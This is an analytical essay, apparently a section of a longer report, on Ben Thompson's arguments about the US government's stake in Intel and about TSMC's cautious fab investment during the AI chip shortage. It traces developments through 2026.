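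Thompson supported the government's purchase of a stake in Intel even though he said it was a terrible idea. In *This Week in Stratechery*, Thompson and Sharp summarized his view that the widespread condemnation was completely justified, but that a future without American ownership of chipmaking knowledge would be worse. The government's shares amounted to an implicit promise that Intel Foundry would not disappear. In the full article, he called the purchase "the least bad option" and said it was very likely to fail. He wrote that Intel was hostile to customers and still put technical novelty ahead of yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

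### Lincicome's objections

Thompson relied on Scott Lincicome, a trade policy scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, for the case against the purchase, which Lincicome had attacked in the *Washington Post*. Thompson agreed with him about every drawback but argued that most of them also had benefits.

| Lincicome's objection | Thompson's reply |
|---|---|
| Intel will make decisions for political reasons | Staying in manufacturing is arguably a political decision, and the country needs it |
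| The board will put the government's interests ahead of its duty to shareholders | That could mean putting the long term first, which would have saved Intel earlier |
| Other companies will feel pressure to buy from Intel | Intel needs those orders to survive and to improve |
| The deal will put competitors at a disadvantage | If TSMC and Samsung suffer for not making chips in the United States, they may build more there |
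| Private investors will put money in the wrong places | More private money for American manufacturing is a good thing |

Lincicome also argued that chipmaking requires nimble decisions, which political oversight would slow down. Thompson answered that Intel's problems came from choices it had made decades earlier, and that a country that gives up leading-edge chipmaking never regains it. He also thought the usual complaint that state aid crowds out new firms did not apply, because even a startup with hundreds of billions of dollars would need decades to learn chipmaking, and customers would still prefer TSMC.

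Thompson's strongest point is that Lincicome's column mentioned China but not as a security matter, and Lincicome's Twitter thread mentioned neither China nor Taiwan. Someone who thinks the United States can safely rely on TSMC has no reason to accept the deal's drawbacks, but a critic of the deal who doubts this needs another way to keep an American manufacturer going.

His reply about pressure on customers is weaker. The pressure would most likely fall on American chip designers, and worse or late chips would hurt them. The reply also conflicts with *Intel Problems*, where Thompson wanted the foundry to depend on winning customers because he thought nothing else would change its habits. A foundry has less reason to improve if the government will not let it fail and its customers buy under pressure.

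### Is the promise credible?

The government's stake doesn't by itself commit Intel to manufacturing. Thompson said that Intel could earn higher margins by giving up manufacturing, so a shareholder that cared only about returns might welcome the exit. The government also has a security interest in the fabs, but it had that interest before it owned any shares.

The deal also gave the government a warrant, a right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's share of the foundry business falls below 51%. The warrant makes it more expensive for Intel to sell the fabs, including through the kind of split Thompson had recommended, but it does not clearly penalize Intel for keeping them and declining to build 14A. In the same deal, the government gave up a more direct form of leverage, its right to take back $2.2 billion in earlier grants if Intel fell short.

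The government can still influence Intel without a board seat. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump publicly demanded that Tan resign. In *Intel Is Off Life Support But Needs Intensive Care*, the *Bloomberg* columnist Lee (2026) compared the arrangement to a ransom payment. A president who has invested publicly in Intel would probably object loudly if the company abandoned its fabs. But a later president could sell the shares, and Thompson worries mainly about the 2030s and beyond. A long-term purchase contract would have given customers a firmer guarantee and brought Intel orders, but it would have needed new money, which the stake did not.

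### What has happened since

Less than a month after the government's purchase, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel at $23.28 a share. Intel would design and make PC chips with Nvidia graphics and custom x86 processors for Nvidia's data center systems. Nvidia did not commit to having Intel make its AI chips, the work Thompson had wanted to subsidize. In his summary on Stratechery's *Intel* page, Thompson called the deal historic and good for both companies, but said it did not solve Intel's fundamental problems or the country's.

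Intel then ran into a shortage that few had expected, as AI systems that carry out long tasks sharply raised demand for the general-purpose processors it makes. The company had canceled fabs in three countries before it ran out of capacity (James, 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*). In early 2026, Thompson criticized what he called Intel's mistaken pessimism, arguing that it was missing a huge opportunity because it had sold off capacity.

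In April Intel reported quarterly revenue of $13.6 billion, 11% above analysts' estimates, and its shares rose 20% after hours, according to Coogan in *Intel Rips*. The government's stake had already been worth about $10.1 billion at the price Nvidia paid. These gains counter the complaint that taxpayers were buying into a dying company, but they are little evidence of whether the foundry can win customers. According to third-party notes on Thompson's update, *Intel Earnings, Intel's Differentiation?, Whither Terafab* (2026), he thought Intel was winning because it had chips to sell, not because its chips were better. Intel's finance chief had said the company was clearing inventory by selling downgraded parts and old products it had shelved.

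There were also signs of outside interest in Intel's newest processes. In the April update, Thompson asked what was going on with Terafab, a giant chip factory that Elon Musk has proposed. The investment newsletter Trader Insights Media described Musk's carmaker Tesla as the first major customer for 14A but gave no order size. In another 2026 update, Thompson argued that Apple had economic reasons to work with Intel, though in early 2025 he had written that Apple had no reason to take the risk.

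On November 18, 2026, Tan announced that Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unnamed company would use 18A-P, an improved version of the process. 18A-P had entered risk production, the trial stage before full manufacturing, in June. *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* (박, 2026) noted that Intel had not disclosed the volume or date of mass production, so outsiders could not estimate the revenue. The same day, Intel (2026) announced a broader agreement with Microsoft covering server processors and advanced packaging. Microsoft will use Intel's packaging to connect pieces of silicon in its own chips, which is separate from having Intel make the silicon.

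The 18A contract came fifteen months after the government bought its stake. The stake may have reassured the customer, but a working process or a shortage of capacity at TSMC might also explain the contract. Tan had also said Intel could afford 18A without outside customers, so whether Intel gets large, binding orders for 14A is a harder test of Thompson's argument.

Thompson also considered a more optimistic case, described in the April notes, that reverses his original argument for the foundry, which was that Intel needed other companies' orders to pay for new processes. If demand for processors stays this high while TSMC's limited capacity holds back Intel's competitors, Intel's own chips could cover much more of the cost. Intel would then be close to the integrated model that Thompson urged it to leave in 2013. That would keep advanced fabs running in the United States, but Nvidia and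 Apple would still depend on Taiwan unless Intel set aside capacity for them.

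## Is TSMC's caution limiting the supply of AI chips?

Thompson's security argument for a second foundry had persuaded few chip designers to leave TSMC. In January 2026, in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, he gave them a commercial reason. He argued that TSMC had built too few fabs in the years after ChatGPT appeared, and that the shortage was already costing the biggest technology companies revenue and would cost them far more by the end of the decade. He calls this limit on chip supply the TSMC brake. In an update the previous fall, he had described OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as trying to speed up the AI buildout and TSMC's Wei as slowing it down.

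The evidence is TSMC's capital expenditure, its spending on fabs and other long-lived assets. TSMC raised this sharply in 2021, when pandemic shortages and expectations for 5G made growth look safe, then kept it roughly flat, with slight cuts in both 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data center companies, soon began spending heavily on AI. TSMC's spending rose 37% to $41 billion in 2025, and in January it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026.

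That money takes years to produce chips. In LSEG's transcript, *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build. He said the 2026 budget would add almost nothing to supply that year, a little in 2027, and significantly more in 2028 and 2029. Thompson therefore blames the current shortage on the flat budgets of 2023 and 2024. He expected another shortage around 2029, because the increase planned for 2026, 32% at its midpoint, was smaller than both the previous year's increase and the hyperscalers' growth.

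Executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had said on recent earnings calls that demand for AI computing exceeded their capacity. Wei had asked cloud companies whether electricity would hold them back. They answered that they had started work on power five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". The companies had a reason to tell their supplier this, since they wanted more wafers, but Wei said he had also looked into the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems, and he agreed with them.

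### Why TSMC held back

Wei admitted he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real, and said careless investment would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. Thompson thinks this caution is rational, because depreciation continues whether or not a fab has customers.

For example, a hypothetical fab costs $20 billion, which its owner writes off over five years at $4 billion a year.

| | Sales | Other costs | Yearly write-off | Profit |
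|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $9 billion | $1.8 billion | $4 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Half full | $4.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $4 billion | −$0.4 billion |

Sales fall by half, but the write-off stays the same, so a very profitable fab starts losing money.

These numbers alone would not justify much caution, since the full fab earns eight times what the half-full one loses. The larger danger, which Thompson also describes, is that spare capacity holds down prices for years. Suppose the company owns ten other full fabs of the same size, and a glut forces it to cut prices by 10%. It would lose another $9 billion a year. A newcomer with no other fabs would not face that loss, which helps explain why a rival might build when TSMC would not.

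TSMC had just been through a mild slump when it trimmed its budget. SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that the company's shipments had fallen to 3.2 million wafers in the first quarter and that it was underusing its 7-nanometer lines, although it was not cutting prices. Thompson leaves out the slump when he explains that TSMC "didn't buy the hype" about AI. But the slump does not fully excuse the cut, because demand for TSMC's newer 3-nanometer process already exceeded supply.

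### The case for giving TSMC a rival

Thompson argues that by avoiding the risk of building too much, TSMC passes a different risk to its customers. If there are too few chips in 2028, the hyperscalers will miss out on revenue, possibly hundreds of billions of dollars. They find this easy to overlook because missed sales don't bankrupt anyone. He says begging TSMC to build more won't work because TSMC would have to accept the risk of overbuilding, which it has already declined.

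Thompson thinks only the fear of losing business to Samsung or Intel would change TSMC's behavior. In his interview with John Collison, the president of the payments company Stripe, he compared TSMC with the three big makers of memory chips. Each knows that building too much will lower prices, but builds anyway because the other two will. A second strong foundry would add its own fabs and push TSMC to add more.

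This was a change of emphasis for Thompson. In August 2025, in *U.S. Intel*, he wrote that TSMC was "aggressively investing to meet the AI moment", and used that to explain why no sensible chip designer would go elsewhere. Five months later he quoted the same passage in an article arguing that TSMC invested too little and that designers should help create an alternative. TSMC's spending did rise quickly in 2025, so the first description had some basis, but he later judged TSMC's investment by what its customers wanted rather than by its own past.

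Thompson expects companies' need for more chips to reduce dependence on Taiwan where fear of war has failed. Companies are reluctant to pay for insurance against a Chinese attack because the attack may never come, TSMC is the better supplier until it does, and each company would rather let another one pay. A chip shortage, however, costs them revenue every quarter. Thompson told Collison that if companies build up Intel or Samsung to get more chips, they will get the geopolitical insurance "for free".

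But the commercial motive has some of the same weaknesses. If Microsoft paid to make Intel a credible foundry and TSMC responded by expanding, Amazon and Google would get more chips without paying anything. Thompson also said that customers fear TSMC will punish them for going elsewhere, since it decides who gets scarce wafers. A shortage gives customers a reason to look for another supplier, but it also makes offending TSMC riskier.

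The insurance might not offer much protection, either. TSMC plans 13 new fabs in Taiwan over the next several years, so if competition made it build faster, much of the new capacity could be there. Samsung's South Korean fabs are also within easy reach of China. Intel's American fabs would diversify supply much more, but only if Intel could win the orders.

### Could a second foundry add chips soon enough?

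Wei said in January that chip designers need two to three years to learn to use an advanced process fully and prepare a product, and another one to two years to reach high volume. A company that turned to Intel that month would get large numbers of chips between early 2029 and early 2031. Wei benefits from making a switch sound slow, but Thompson also says switching takes years. The chips would arrive too late for a shortage in 2028 and may be just in time for the one Thompson predicted around 2029.

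A credible threat could work faster, because TSMC would respond before the rival delivered anything. LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) provides some evidence for this, since Wei said there that TSMC always considers the competition when it plans capacity. In October he went further, saying that TSMC had no intention of leaving business opportunities to others, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. But when an analyst asked in July why the budget had grown, Wei named rising demand first and higher equipment prices second. That suggests TSMC will spend more when demand grows, even without a stronger rival.

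Memory complicates Thompson's argument, because three companies compete to make it and it was still in short supply in 2026. He predicts that they will have built too much within a few years. If he is right, competition leads to more building, but it doesn't prevent shortages and it causes the gluts that TSMC is trying to avoid. The shortage has also been expensive for memory buyers. In July Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin (the share of sales left after production costs), which was 86% when TSMC's was about 68%. He said his customers could not survive if TSMC suddenly raised its prices four or five times over.

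### Sharing the risk by contract

Collison asked why TSMC could not make a customer pay for an entire fab. Thompson said this was "probably what they need to get to", and recalled that Apple had prepaid for much of TSMC's expansion in the 2010s. He still preferred that customers pay once to create a competitor, because under a monopoly they would have to keep paying to overcome the monopolist's caution.

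A simple prepayment might not accomplish much, because TSMC already has money to build with. It held $110 billion in cash and securities in mid-2026, but it has no guarantee that customers will still want the chips in 2029. A contract that made them pay for capacity whether or not they used it would directly reduce that risk. In the invented example, customers who had agreed to pay for half of any unused capacity would owe $2.25 billion when the fab was half full, turning the fab's $0.4 billion loss into a $1.85 billion profit.

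Such contracts could start as soon as the two sides agreed, without anyone redesigning chips for another foundry's process. A second foundry might not be cheaper, since Thompson estimated in 2024 that keeping Intel's foundry in business would take purchase guarantees worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But contracts with TSMC would not reduce dependence on Taiwan unless they specified fabs elsewhere. They also require hyperscalers to commit money to chips they may not need, and a company that refuses is less certain about future demand than its executives sound on earnings calls.

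### Wafers, memory, packaging and power

Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) gave the most detailed support for Thompson's diagnosis in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, published by SemiAnalysis in March. They named TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers as one of the biggest constraints on AI computing, if not the biggest. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD were all moving their main AI chips to that process at about the same time. TSMC could not install more machines because it had run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free area where they stand. They expected TSMC to remain unable to meet demand for two years.

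More wafers would not help much without more memory. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI chips would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin processors. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues ranked memory as the next biggest constraint and thought the shortage of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, was easing.

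By July the packaging shortage looked worse. Wei said TSMC's capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's competing technology because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. So a second supplier was already relieving one bottleneck, which modestly supports Thompson's case. But packaging is a separate business from making wafers, and Wei's lack of concern about Intel suggests that competition in packaging won't push TSMC to build more fabs.

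The shortage has also reached Apple, which once had priority on TSMC's newest process. Thompson wrote in the spring of 2026 that Apple was short of both memory and chips, according to a summary on Stratechery's *TSMC* page. Later that year he wrote that chip shortages, not memory, were limiting Apple's earnings. This fits the estimate by Chiam and colleagues that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, displacing most phone and PC chips.

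### TSMC's spending since January 2026

In April TSMC said its spending would come in near the top of its January range. Culpium's *TSMC to Musk* (2026) imagined that customers were disappointed not to get a higher forecast. It also described how TSMC had taken the unusual step of closing some profitable old production lines to make room for leading-edge work. TSMC's wafer shipments in the first quarter were 28.1% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth in six years, so output was rising well before the new fabs could open.

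Accounts of Thompson's reaction conflict. According to the summary on his own site, Stratechery, TSMC's earnings suggest its leadership is "not truly bought into the AI growth story". Ray Data Co's *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026), a set of third-party notes on the same update, reports that he concluded TSMC had moved from skeptical to bought-in. Stratechery's summary is the better guide to his conclusion. The notes do explain that the news was significant because TSMC was adding 3-nanometer fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, although it does not normally expand a process that has already reached its planned capacity.

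According to the notes, Thompson expected those fabs to serve mainly Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are so large that a single defect ruins much more silicon than it would on a small Apple chip, so the company has usually waited for a process to mature and then taken over capacity built for Apple. But its Rubin chips need more wafers than Apple frees up.

TSMC raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion in July. *TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026) reported that the higher spending had weighed on investor sentiment despite strong results. Wei was still discounting what customers told him. He said he believed each one was telling the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC was checking progress at AI data centers to make sure its chips would not sit in storage. When an analyst asked whether demand for the newest processes exceeded supply by more than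 30% to 50%, Wei would not give a number but called the gap "very big".

In October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from slightly above 40% to 44% but did not change its capital spending budget, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Wei said the company had nearly 25 construction projects under way, and he announced another 3-nanometer fab in Taiwan for the first half of 2028. The second Arizona fab, once due in 2028, would start production in the third quarter of 2027. 张 cited an average forecast of $75 billion for TSMC's 2027 spending and a forecast of $90 billion from the bank UBS.

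MBI Deep Dives' *TSMC 3Q’26* concluded that TSMC "has been easing off that brake all year". The budget supports this, since its midpoint implies that spending will rise about 52% in 2026, compared with the 32% increase that Thompson criticized in January. But sales have grown almost as fast. Capital expenditure was about 33% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 and 34% in 2025, and the company's latest forecasts imply about 35% for 2026. TSMC is expanding quickly because its business is growing quickly, and it is betting only slightly more on future demand relative to its size. Some of the extra money also pays for more expensive equipment rather than more capacity.

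Wei also said in October that TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Musk's proposed Terafab, and that TSMC would have to run any fab involved. If they reach a deal, Terafab could supply more chips without giving TSMC the competitor Thompson wants.

### From chips to politics

By November 2026 Thompson thought another limit might prove more important. In *AI on the Ballot*, he wrote that computing had been scarce but its supply had grown, that memory was now short but its supply would grow too, and that a looming power shortage would be fixed. "The final constraint is political", he concluded, because communities can refuse to permit data centers. Nearly every local ballot measure against them had won or was winning. Texas, with more than a quarter of planned US data center capacity, had stopped issuing new permits in September, and its voters had just elected a governor who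 promised a moratorium on construction. He did not claim that the opposition would be permanent.

His remark that computing had already ramped up is hard to reconcile with the gap Wei described in July, or with his own report that Apple was short of chips. The political limit could become the tighter one later, as TSMC's new fabs open in 2028 and 2029. Wei's caution would then look wise, since TSMC would have avoided some of the excess capacity he feared. Thompson noted that operators could still rebuild existing data centers with more efficient Nvidia chips, so demand for TSMC's newest processes would not disappear.

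A limit on data centers would also weaken the commercial case for a second foundry. Thompson wrote in November that hyperscalers' investors might welcome an excuse for the companies to spend less, since every competitor would face the same restriction. TSMC's shortage also affects all the hyperscalers, and one that can accept a limit its rivals share has less reason to pay Intel or Samsung to relieve the shortage.
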